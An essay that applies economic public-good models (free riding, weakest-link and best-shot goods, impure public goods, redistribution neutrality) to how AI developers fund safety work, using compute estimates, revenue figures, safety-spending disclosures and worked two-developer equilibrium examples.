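# Public-good models applied to inequality among AI developers

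## How public-good models treat unequal contributors

Public-good models in economics describe how much people or organisations voluntarily contribute to something they all share, such as clean air, a flood defence or a military alliance. Since the 1980s, a central question has been what happens to total contributions when some contributors are much richer than others. The same question arises for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because they differ widely in computing power, revenue, staff and technical position, and part of each company's safety spending also protects its competitors and the public.

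Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training takes data, skilled researchers and very large numbers of specialised chips, which provide computing capacity, or "compute". Developers earn money by selling access to the finished models. Safety work draws on the same chips and people. It includes research into how models work and how to make them behave as intended, testing for dangerous abilities before release, safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, and security against theft of a model's parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. It also includes restraint, which means delaying or slowing a training run or a release, and which takes time more than chips.

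### Why companies may underpay for safety

Economists call a good public when it is non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). A streetlight is a public good, while a bowl of rice meets neither condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of two people, Bob and Sally, who would each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150. If they split the cost equally, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the station never goes on air, even though both would be better off if they split the cost.

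Free riding is enjoying what others pay for without paying. When Bob and Sally both refuse to contribute, the result is a contribution equilibrium, meaning a set of contributions in which nobody gains by changing their own, given what the others give. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It is stable but not necessarily good for anyone.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It defines AI safety broadly, as the measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harms from AI systems, including biased decisions and breaches of privacy as well as catastrophes. A company that makes its systems safer pays the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, so each company, and each country, can gain by leaving the expense to others.

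Public-good models distinguish the private parts of AI safety from the public ones. Compute, research funding and specialised talent are private inputs, since using them for one purpose leaves less for another. A chip running a safety test, for example, can't train a model at the same time. The knowledge these inputs produce is often public. Methods for interpreting a model's internal workings tend to spread through open papers and code, even where intellectual property law delays them. Technology or secrecy can make a good less public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts stopped being a public good once digital technology let broadcasters exclude non-payers. A developer that keeps a safety technique secret similarly excludes its rivals from the technique, though it can't exclude them from the benefits of fewer accidents.

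### The standard model

Bob and Sally face a yes-or-no choice, whereas developers can give more or less. For that case economists mostly start from a model that Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian published in 1986. As Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, set it out, each player *i* has a fixed wealth *w* and divides it between private use *x* and a contribution *g*:

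*xᵢ + gᵢ = wᵢ*

The level of the public good, *G*, is the sum of all contributions. Each player's satisfaction depends on its own *x* and on *G*, and all players choose at the same time. The model also assumes "normality", meaning roughly that a richer player wants more of both *x* and *G*. Under these assumptions, the model has exactly one equilibrium.

Wealth matters in this model largely because it determines who contributes. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, separate contributors from noncontributors, who give nothing and enjoy what the others provide. If everyone has the same tastes, a single level of wealth divides the two groups. Moving wealth from one contributor to another leaves the total contribution unchanged as long as both keep contributing, as the economist Peter Warr found in 1983, but moving it between a contributor and a noncontributor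 generally changes the total. Researchers have since applied the model to military coalitions, household spending, environmental problems and open-source software, so applying it to AI companies would not be unusual.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

The level of a public good can depend on the smallest or largest contribution rather than the sum. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, whose inhabitants each build a dyke against the rising sea. Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The water comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everyone's protection equals the height of that dyke. This is a weakest-link good, meaning that the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. The level of a best-shot good is the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for the same vaccine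 and one finds it, the weaker efforts of the others add nothing.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) also describes goods that fall between the sum and the minimum. The level of such a good is a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. Giving every contribution a weight of 1 produces the ordinary sum, while giving the smallest a weight of 1 and the rest 0 produces the weakest link. If the weights decline gradually, the smallest contributions count most but the larger ones still count. For example, contributions of 1, 3 and 5 have a sum of 9 and a minimum of 1, while weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give 3.75. Much real safety work probably falls between the sum and the minimum.

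The rule also changes the incentives. Free riding benefits nobody on Anarchia, because a resident who builds nothing floods along with the rest. Brooks reproduces a two-player version from a later textbook, in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. Each player gains 1 if both contribute, while a player who contributes alone loses 1. Each therefore wants to match the other, so "both contribute" and "neither contributes" are both equilibria, and the difficulty is trusting the other player to contribute.

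If residents can build dykes of any height, there are many more equilibria. Cornes and Hartley show that any height shared by all residents is an equilibrium, from zero up to the height that the least demanding resident would choose. Hirshleifer expected residents to settle at the top of that range, but Cornes and Hartley reply that experiments have not supported this. A rich resident can't improve protection by building higher, because any height above the lowest dyke is wasted. Best-shot goods typically have several equilibria too, but there the players have to settle who contributes, and everyone else is glad to leave the work to that player.

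Brooks raises a good objection to the island story, which is that a nervous resident can build a dyke around all of their own land. On a square island divided between two people, that dyke would be as long as three sides of the island instead of two, but it would keep the resident dry whatever the neighbour does. The weakest-link rule therefore holds only where nobody can protect themselves alone. Whether that is true for AI depends on the danger. A developer can guard its own servers against thieves without a rival's help, but it can't protect itself alone from an epidemic that somebody starts using a rival's model.

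Blomquist and colleagues find AI examples for all three rules. Shared standards for assessing safety depend on the combined effort of many parties, and they warn that developers may move to places with looser rules if participation is patchy. Basic safety capacity and monitoring are weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, much as a disease can spread from the one country that fails to detect it. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) is a candidate for best shot, because one breakthrough could serve everybody, so it makes sense to concentrate resources on it and then distribute the result. They argue by analogy, without measurements, and consider countries at least as often as companies. The classification still matters in practice, because concentrating resources helps with a best-shot good but may do nothing for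 a weakest-link one.

### Safety that also pays its developer

A pure public good depends on the sum of contributions and benefits everyone equally, whoever paid for it. Economists call a public good impure when it also gives its contributor a private return. Safety work is often impure in this sense. For example, testing that catches a faulty model before release spares the public some harm and the developer angry customers.

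Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, modelled goods that give the buyer a private benefit as well as a public one. Each unit yields a fixed amount of both, and the buyer keeps buying until the price equals what the two together are worth to them. Suppose a round of testing costs a developer 10 and protects 7 worth of its own sales. The developer will run the test if the shared benefit is worth at least 3 to it, rather than the 10 required without the private return.

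In the standard model, contributors give less when others give more. They have less reason to cut back when the good is impure, because a rival's testing can't replace the private benefit a developer gets from its own. Cornes and Sandler show that a person may even give more when others do, if the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of the shared benefit makes the private one more valuable. For example, if careful testing by rivals made customers willing to trust AI with important work, a reputation for careful testing might be worth more to each developer, but whether this happens is an empirical question. Cornes and Sandler also prefer the term "easy riding" for the usual shortfall, since most people who contribute too little still contribute something.

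In Cornes and Sandler's model, the private return from contributing to a public good harms nobody. In AI safety it might, because some safety research also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Work on reliability improves the product, and methods for supervising advanced models may advance general abilities too. A gain in capability may add to the danger or alarm a rival, and a government may want to keep the research secret for that reason. Companies can also present capability research as safety research, which makes figures for safety spending harder to trust. Blomquist and colleagues consider monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms easier to separate from capability.

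Their other doubts concern the label "global public good". The label may spread responsibility so widely that the few companies and states able to act feel less responsible. Developing countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their access to AI, as they feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrial growth. And if everyone expects companies to share their safety advances while bearing the costs, companies may invest less in making them.

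The worry about responsibility seems to apply less to the models than to the slogan, because the models don't require everyone to contribute equally. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they would supply the good whatever others did. The worry about investment is harder to dismiss because it is a form of the free-rider problem.

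### Endowment and lead

People who call AI companies "rich" or "poor" often conflate two inequalities, one in endowment and one in lead. A developer's endowment is the resources, such as chips, money and staff time, that it can divide between safety and its own ends. It corresponds to wealth in the models. A lead is the distance, in capability or in months, between the developer with the most capable model (the leader) and the next developer. Any developer that trails the leader is a laggard. A company with a large advertising or cloud business may have a larger endowment than the leader and still be a laggard.

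A developer can spend part of its endowment on safety by moving compute from training to testing, which means giving up whatever that compute would have produced in training. A lead is measured relative to a rival, so a developer can lose it without spending anything if the rival speeds up. A developer can also give up part of its lead while using few resources. For example, if a developer three months ahead pauses for one month and its rival continues, the lead shrinks to about two months.

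In the standard model, a player cares about its own private use of resources and about total safety, but not about a rival's private use. In a race, the rival's private use matters too, because it includes training that moves the rival forward. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that hesitate to invest in safety because they fear a competitor will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. All of them end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. A larger endowment and a longer lead may affect safety differently, so economists use separate race models for leads.

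### Two developers and 12 units of compute

In a small example that varies only the endowments, two developers have 12 units of compute between them, split 6–6, 8–4 or 10–2. Each divides its units between safety, *g*, and private use, *x*, which means training and running its own products. Its payoff is *x* × *G*, where *G* is the level of safety that both enjoy. Multiplication is a simple way to express that a developer wants both private use and safety, because the payoff is zero if either is zero.

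To illustrate the arithmetic, if the larger developer in the 8–4 split puts 3 units into safety and the smaller one puts in 1, they have 5 and 3 units left for private use.

| How contributions combine | Safety level *G* | Larger developer's payoff | Smaller developer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Maximum (best shot) | 3 | 15 | 9 |

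None of the three rows is an equilibrium. Under the minimum, the larger developer could take back 2 of its 3 units without lowering safety, which would raise its payoff from 5 to 7. Under the maximum, the smaller developer could take back its single unit and raise its payoff from 9 to 12. Under the sum, the larger developer would do slightly better by raising its contribution from 3 to 3.5 units, for a payoff of 20.25.

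The example leaves out a lot. The total endowment is fixed, so one developer can gain only if the other loses, whereas real developers' endowments can all rise at once. Neither developer cares how many units its rival trains with, so the example omits competition for the lead. It also uses compute to represent all of a developer's resources, although the company with the most chips may not have the most revenue or the best researchers.

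## What counts as wealth: five US developers compared

Compute, revenue, investors' money and staff could each represent wealth in the models. A developer must be able to divide the resource between safety and private use, and to turn it into safety. For results about redistribution, such as Warr's, the resource must also be transferable between developers.

### Compute in December 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The medians and 90% ranges below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the shares are calculated from the medians.

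| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI divisions of Google and Meta. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought. OpenAI probably had the most compute, but its estimated range overlaps heavily with DeepMind's. The estimates leave out Chinese developers.

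Developers rarely reveal which chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates this from other figures. It sets a range for each uncertain quantity, draws values from those ranges many times, and reports the median and the band containing 90% of the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method for each company. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into a chip count using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so this estimate looks fairly reliable.

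The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because it starts from a rival's guess. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, which comes to 1.19 million H100-equivalents at roughly 865 per megawatt. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which fits poorly with a fleet about two-thirds the size of OpenAI's, though Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. In support of the estimate, two Amazon campuses alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents.

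The DeepMind estimate starts from the 5.0 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. About 69% of them were probably running, and DeepMind may have used 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million. The 46% is mostly judgement, because Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but not how much of either half goes to DeepMind. Meta's chips are also split, between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of that split "vibe-sy".

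The SpaceXAI range is narrow because SpaceX has published chip counts for Colossus, its data-centre complex near Memphis. The documentation gives a median of 635,000 instead of 615,000, a difference too small to matter here.

### Use and ownership

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but rented some of its compute to outside customers, including Anthropic. A ranking by ownership would put Google first, Meta second and SpaceX third, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom.

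The chips a developer uses are a closer match to wealth in the public-good models. OpenAI can move a rented chip from training to safety testing, but DeepMind can't do that with a chip that another part of Google is using to choose advertisements. Counting use may overstate Anthropic's wealth, though. Roughly 10% of its compute in 2025 was chips serving customers who bought access to its models through cloud companies, and Anthropic may not be able to reassign those chips to research. Google's management could also give DeepMind more chips by taking them from other businesses, so DeepMind's endowment could be the 1.58 million it used or, at the extreme, the 3.4 million that Google had running.

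### How unequal the five are

The largest of the five medians is about 2.8 times the smallest (1,743,000 ÷ 615,000). That ratio ignores the three developers in between, so economists often use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as holdings become more unequal. With five developers it can't exceed 0.8, the value if one of them had everything. The formula is:

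*Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs ÷ (number of developers × total)*

The Gini coefficient for the five developers' computing power is about 0.19, calculated from the gap between each pair in thousands of H100-equivalents. OpenAI is ahead of DeepMind by 160, Anthropic by 553, Meta by 747 and SpaceXAI by 1,128. DeepMind is ahead of Anthropic by 393, Meta by 587 and SpaceXAI by 968. Anthropic is ahead of Meta by 194 and SpaceXAI by 575, and Meta is ahead of SpaceXAI by 381. These ten gaps add up to 5,686. The coefficient is that sum divided by 30,635, which is five times the developers' total of 6,127.

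For comparison, the Gini coefficient is 0.17 for the 8–4 split in the 12-unit example and 0.33 for the 10–2 split. By this measure the five developers are only moderately unequal, but which of them would contribute to safety at these shares depends on the kind of safety work.

The result is sensitive to the estimate for DeepMind. With the other medians unchanged, the coefficient would be 0.26 at the top of DeepMind's range and 0.18 at the bottom. Counting all the chips that Google and Meta had running, instead of only their AI labs' portions, gives about 0.28, though this counts some chips twice because Anthropic rents from Google. The documentation's rougher medians for December 2024 give 0.17. The five developers' total compute roughly quadrupled over the following year, but inequality among them changed little.

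In late November 2026, the newest estimates for all five developers on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* were from September. Partial evidence suggests the order has been changing. SpaceX's Colossus fleet reached about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, of which SpaceXAI kept about 1.1 million. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If they were right, Anthropic has roughly caught up with OpenAI.

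### Revenue, capital and staff

Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI in revenue too. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic's was about $4.5 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows that by August 2026 their combined annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated over a year) was $105 billion, with Anthropic only slightly behind. Anthropic then reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

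That quarter works out to $68 billion a year, well over half of the August total, which would probably put Anthropic ahead. However, Anthropic counts all the revenue when cloud companies sell access to its models, while OpenAI counted only its 20% share of such sales until 2026. OpenAI has estimated that its own accounting rules would have cut Anthropic's revenue by about 25% in early 2026. A cut of that size would reduce $68 billion to $51 billion, so which company comes first may depend on the accounting.

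Revenue is less informative for labs inside larger companies, because those companies' other businesses can pay for the labs' chips. Meta's advertising, for example, brings in more than $200 billion a year. In early 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year and Meta planned $115–135 billion, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* (2026). Those budgets cover far more than frontier AI. Alphabet and OpenAI look similar on research spending alone. Alphabet spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research and development, while OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development.

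The other three depend more on investors. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, but had committed to spending about six times that amount, $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. SpaceX had a market value of around $2 trillion in October, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI made an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025, and investor demand for its shares had weakened by April 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) links the weaker demand to OpenAI's heavy spending on compute.

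Talent is the hardest to compare. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, but still far fewer than DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that OpenAI's headcount includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as DeepMind employees. Headcount is also a poor measure of how good the researchers are.

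| Measure | Order the figures suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Compute used, December 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Compute owned by the whole company, December 2025 | Google, Meta, SpaceX, then OpenAI and Anthropic with very little |
| Revenue from AI models, August–September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic close together; the others not comparable |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | Alphabet, then Meta; the others not comparable |
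| Staff, 2025 | Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic; the others not comparable |

Anthropic is third in compute but first or second in revenue. SpaceXAI is last in compute, yet its parent company rents chips to two of the other four developers.

### Which resource fits the models

Compute fits the role of wealth best, because a developer can divide it almost as finely as it likes, by the chip and by the hour, and much safety work runs on it directly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer splits a stock of compute between research that makes models more capable, safety research and customers.

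Gan's model has two private uses of compute, serving customers and capability research, where the standard model has one. Moving chips from customers to safety doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but moving them from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time and makes customers wait longer for better models. In one set of simulations, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts that to 51%, and cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. These figures depend heavily on the assumed effect of safety research, which nobody has measured well. More generally, two developers with the same compute may have to give up different amounts of value for the same amount of safety, depending on what each would otherwise do with its chips.

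Revenue is divisible and easy to move, but a developer has to buy chips or hire people with it before it produces any safety. Much of it is also already committed. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the quarter when its revenue was $17.0 billion, so it made a small operating loss despite growing 47% in three months. Capital is also divisible and easy to move, but investors expect a return on it, and a company may have promised it to suppliers years ahead.

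The price of compute also depends on how soon the buyer needs it. Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to compute it bought at short notice, which it said costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the short-notice purchases at about $5 billion.

### Renting compute to a rival

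SpaceX's rental contracts are the most direct evidence that compute can move between developers. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and a smaller amount to the startup Reflection AI for $150 million a month. Together, the three contracts are worth about $2.3 billion a month.

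Google's chips are probably from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in which case they too are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That would put the price at roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.20 to $1.50 for the long contracts Meta signed in 2025. A developer with enough revenue can therefore buy compute from a direct competitor, but it may get only a third as much per dollar as Meta did under those earlier contracts.

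A paid rental isn't a transfer of wealth in the sense of Warr's result, because SpaceX receives money in return. Measuring compute alone would leave out that payment. If SpaceXAI had handed 280,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic in December 2025, the Gini coefficient would have risen from 0.19 to 0.22, and the ratio of the largest developer to the smallest from 2.8 to 5.2. SpaceXAI would look much poorer, although its parent company would have the rent and could spend it on new chips. Compute therefore seems the better measure of what a developer can put into safety this month, and money seems better over several years.

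Rented compute is also less secure than owned compute. The contract with Anthropic runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. A competitor therefore controls part of Anthropic's endowment. Anthropic has alternatives, since the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But other suppliers may not have capacity available within 90 days.

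### Are safety researchers the limit?

Money and chips might still buy little safety if there are too few people who know what to do with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for progress in AI software:

*progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*

Labour and compute are complements here. If safety research follows the same formula, which is a guess, doubling the compute of a fixed team raises its output by about 37%. Doubling the output with compute alone takes nearly five times as much compute. In the models, a company with many chips but few safety researchers would then be much less wealthy than its compute suggests.

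Developers can pay to attract researchers. Meta spent $15 billion in 2025 on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and it offered leading researchers very large pay packages. But hiring a safety researcher away from a rival mostly moves that person's contribution from one company to another. If both companies publish their safety research, the total amount published may hardly change until higher pay draws new people into the field.

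AI systems may loosen this limit, because "labour" in the formula can include work by AI. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) turn compute directly into research labour, and OpenAI researchers' use of them, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Tadepalli reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research and development to AI, but argues that the share falls below half once the extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers is taken into account.

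Outsiders can't easily check the evidence behind METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also covers AI research in general, and safety research may benefit less, since it is often harder to tell whether a safety method works than whether a program runs faster. I think scarce researchers still limit what money buys, but less than they did a year or two ago.

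### Measuring compute and safety in one unit

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that developers publish a report on their compute use every two weeks or so and let an independent auditor check the figures. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. The report would include an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities.

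Their example company puts 64% of its compute into capability research and development, 19% into serving customers, and 2% into customer use that feeds back into training. It puts 4% into research that doesn't advance capabilities and 4% into classifiers that check for misuse, and leaves 7% idle. The percentages are illustrative and don't describe any real developer.

Disclosures like these would supply the quantities in the standard model. A company's total compute is its wealth, *w*; the compute in the safety categories is its contribution, *g*; and most of the rest is private use, *x*. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents and the example's percentages would contribute 40,000 each to research and to checking for misuse. Economists could then compare developers' contributions without converting dollars or headcounts.

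The classification would be contentious. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a company to pass off capability research as safety, but it leaves out much impure safety work. In the figures, an hour of compute would also count the same whether a strong or a weak team used it.

A company might also cheat by running capability research on outside chips or mislabeling it. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% that the example company spends on safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026) say in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a separate version of the proposal, that they aren't very confident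 in any given detail.

### What developers have disclosed about safety's share

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a real figure. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research and development led by AI used about 12%. Anthropic chose to report compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

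The 6% is safety research's share of research and development compute, so its share of all Anthropic's compute is lower. If half of the company's compute went to research and development, safety research would take about 3% of the total. These figures exclude any compute Anthropic uses to screen customers' requests, and the estimate covers only one week, which may not be typical. Anthropic made the estimate itself, but it plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

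In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring therefore takes about one-sixth of the combined compute for a monitored job (0.2 ÷ 1.2). These numbers don't show that OpenAI spends more on safety than Anthropic, because OpenAI's figure covers one safeguard where it applies, while Anthropic's is the share of a whole research budget.

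## Published safety research as a pure public good

Published safety research comes closer to a pure public good than most other safety work, because anyone can use it. The benefit isn't perfectly equal, because adopting a method can take compute and staff time. But apart from duplicated work, the stock of published research is roughly the sum of everyone's contributions, so the standard public-good model is the natural one to apply.

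### The industry's pooled fund

Developers have also paid jointly for research by outsiders through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million that began in October 2023. The money came from the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, but the Forum doesn't list either as a donor.

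The fund has made two rounds of grants to independent researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* announced the first in April 2024. That round emphasised standardised ways to evaluate frontier models' capabilities and risks. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 more recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who together received more than $5 million. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that try to detect scheming by AI agents from their visible behaviour alone. Another, Morgan State University, is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. Other grants went to work on biological threats and on groups of interacting AI agents.

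The Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced its own closure, and the Forum has managed the fund since. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. As of September 2026, its news page listed no further round.

Ten million dollars is very little for these donors. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to that much about every 80 minutes. The Alignment Project, a comparable government-led pool, is larger, at £27 million according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to that project in February 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies' safety practices. The small size of the Forum's fund is consistent with free riding, but it could also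 mean that developers prefer to spend on their own researchers.

### Solving the 12-unit example

To see how much two developers would contribute, the example needs a way to vary how much they care about safety. A convenient choice is

*U = (1 − a) ln x + a ln G*

where *x* is private use, *G* is the sum of both contributions, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on safety. The logarithms mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With *a* = 0.5, this formula ranks outcomes exactly as the earlier payoff *x* × *G* did.

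Suppose a developer has endowment *w* and the others contribute *O* in total. If it contributes *g*, it keeps *w* − *g* for itself and everyone enjoys safety of *g* + *O*. It gains by moving compute into safety until the last unit is worth the same in either use:

*(1 − a) ÷ (w − g) = a ÷ (g + O)*

Solving for *g* gives the developer's best response:

*g = aw − (1 − a)O*

If the right-hand side is negative, the developer contributes nothing. A developer on its own would spend a fraction *a* of its endowment on safety, and it cuts back by 1 − *a* units for each unit others supply. If *a* is 0.5, each unit from a rival reduces the developer's own contribution by half a unit.

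In the 6–6 split, each developer's best response is to give 3 minus half of what the other gives. Both developers are at their best response when each gives 2. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

| Endowments | Contributions | Safety level *G* | Private use | Payoffs (*x* × *G*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–6 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 7–5 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
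| 8–4 | 4 and 0 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 10–2 | 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 and 2 | 25 and 10 |

The efficient level of safety is 6 in every row. At that level, no change could make one developer better off without hurting the other. With *a* = 0.5, a developer would be willing to give up *x* ÷ *G* units of private use for one more unit of safety. In the 6–6 row, that is 4 ÷ 4, or 1 unit each, so together they would give up 2 units for a unit of safety that takes only 1 unit to produce. If they agreed to contribute 3 each, safety would reach 6 and both payoffs would rise from 16 to 18.

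Pooling money in a fund doesn't close this gap by itself, since each donor still pays the full cost of whatever it adds, but matching contributions could. Faias and colleagues describe a 1994 result by Varian in which two contributors both gain if each subsidises the other's contributions. In the 6–6 example, suppose each developer pays half the cost of its rival's safety work. Each unit of safety then costs its supplier only half a unit, so each developer supplies 3 and total safety reaches the efficient level of 6. The developers would have to verify each other's spending, which they can't easily do now.

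AI developers may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead argues that even a groundless fear of prosecution can deter companies from working together on safety. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of coordination are legal.

### Why redistribution can leave safety unchanged

Safety stays at 4 in the first three rows of the table, although the richer developer's endowment rises from 6 to 8. Warr's neutrality result, which Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended in 1986, explains why. A transfer between contributors changes neither total safety nor anyone's private use, as long as nobody loses more than they were contributing. When a one-unit transfer turns 6–6 into 7–5, the developer that loses the unit contributes one unit less and the other contributes one unit more.

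The two changes offset each other exactly. The condition for the best response implies that every contributor keeps the same amount for private use, (1 − *a*)*G* ÷ *a*, and puts everything above that into safety. Adding up the contributions of *n* contributors with a combined endowment of *W* gives

*G = aW ÷ (a + n(1 − a))*

For two contributors with 12 units and a weight of 0.5, this is 6 ÷ 1.5, or 4. The formula depends on their combined wealth and their number, but not on how much each one has. The 1986 result holds without logarithms, since Faias and colleagues prove a version that assumes only that each contributor optimises and that richer contributors want more of the public good.

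Contributors with the same tastes therefore all end up equally well off. In the 8–4 split, the richer developer has twice the endowment but the same payoff, because it spends its entire advantage on safety that both enjoy. Neutrality also casts doubt on one benefit Felstead sees in pooled compute, support for smaller labs. If the smaller lab was already contributing, the model predicts that a gift of compute would not change total safety.

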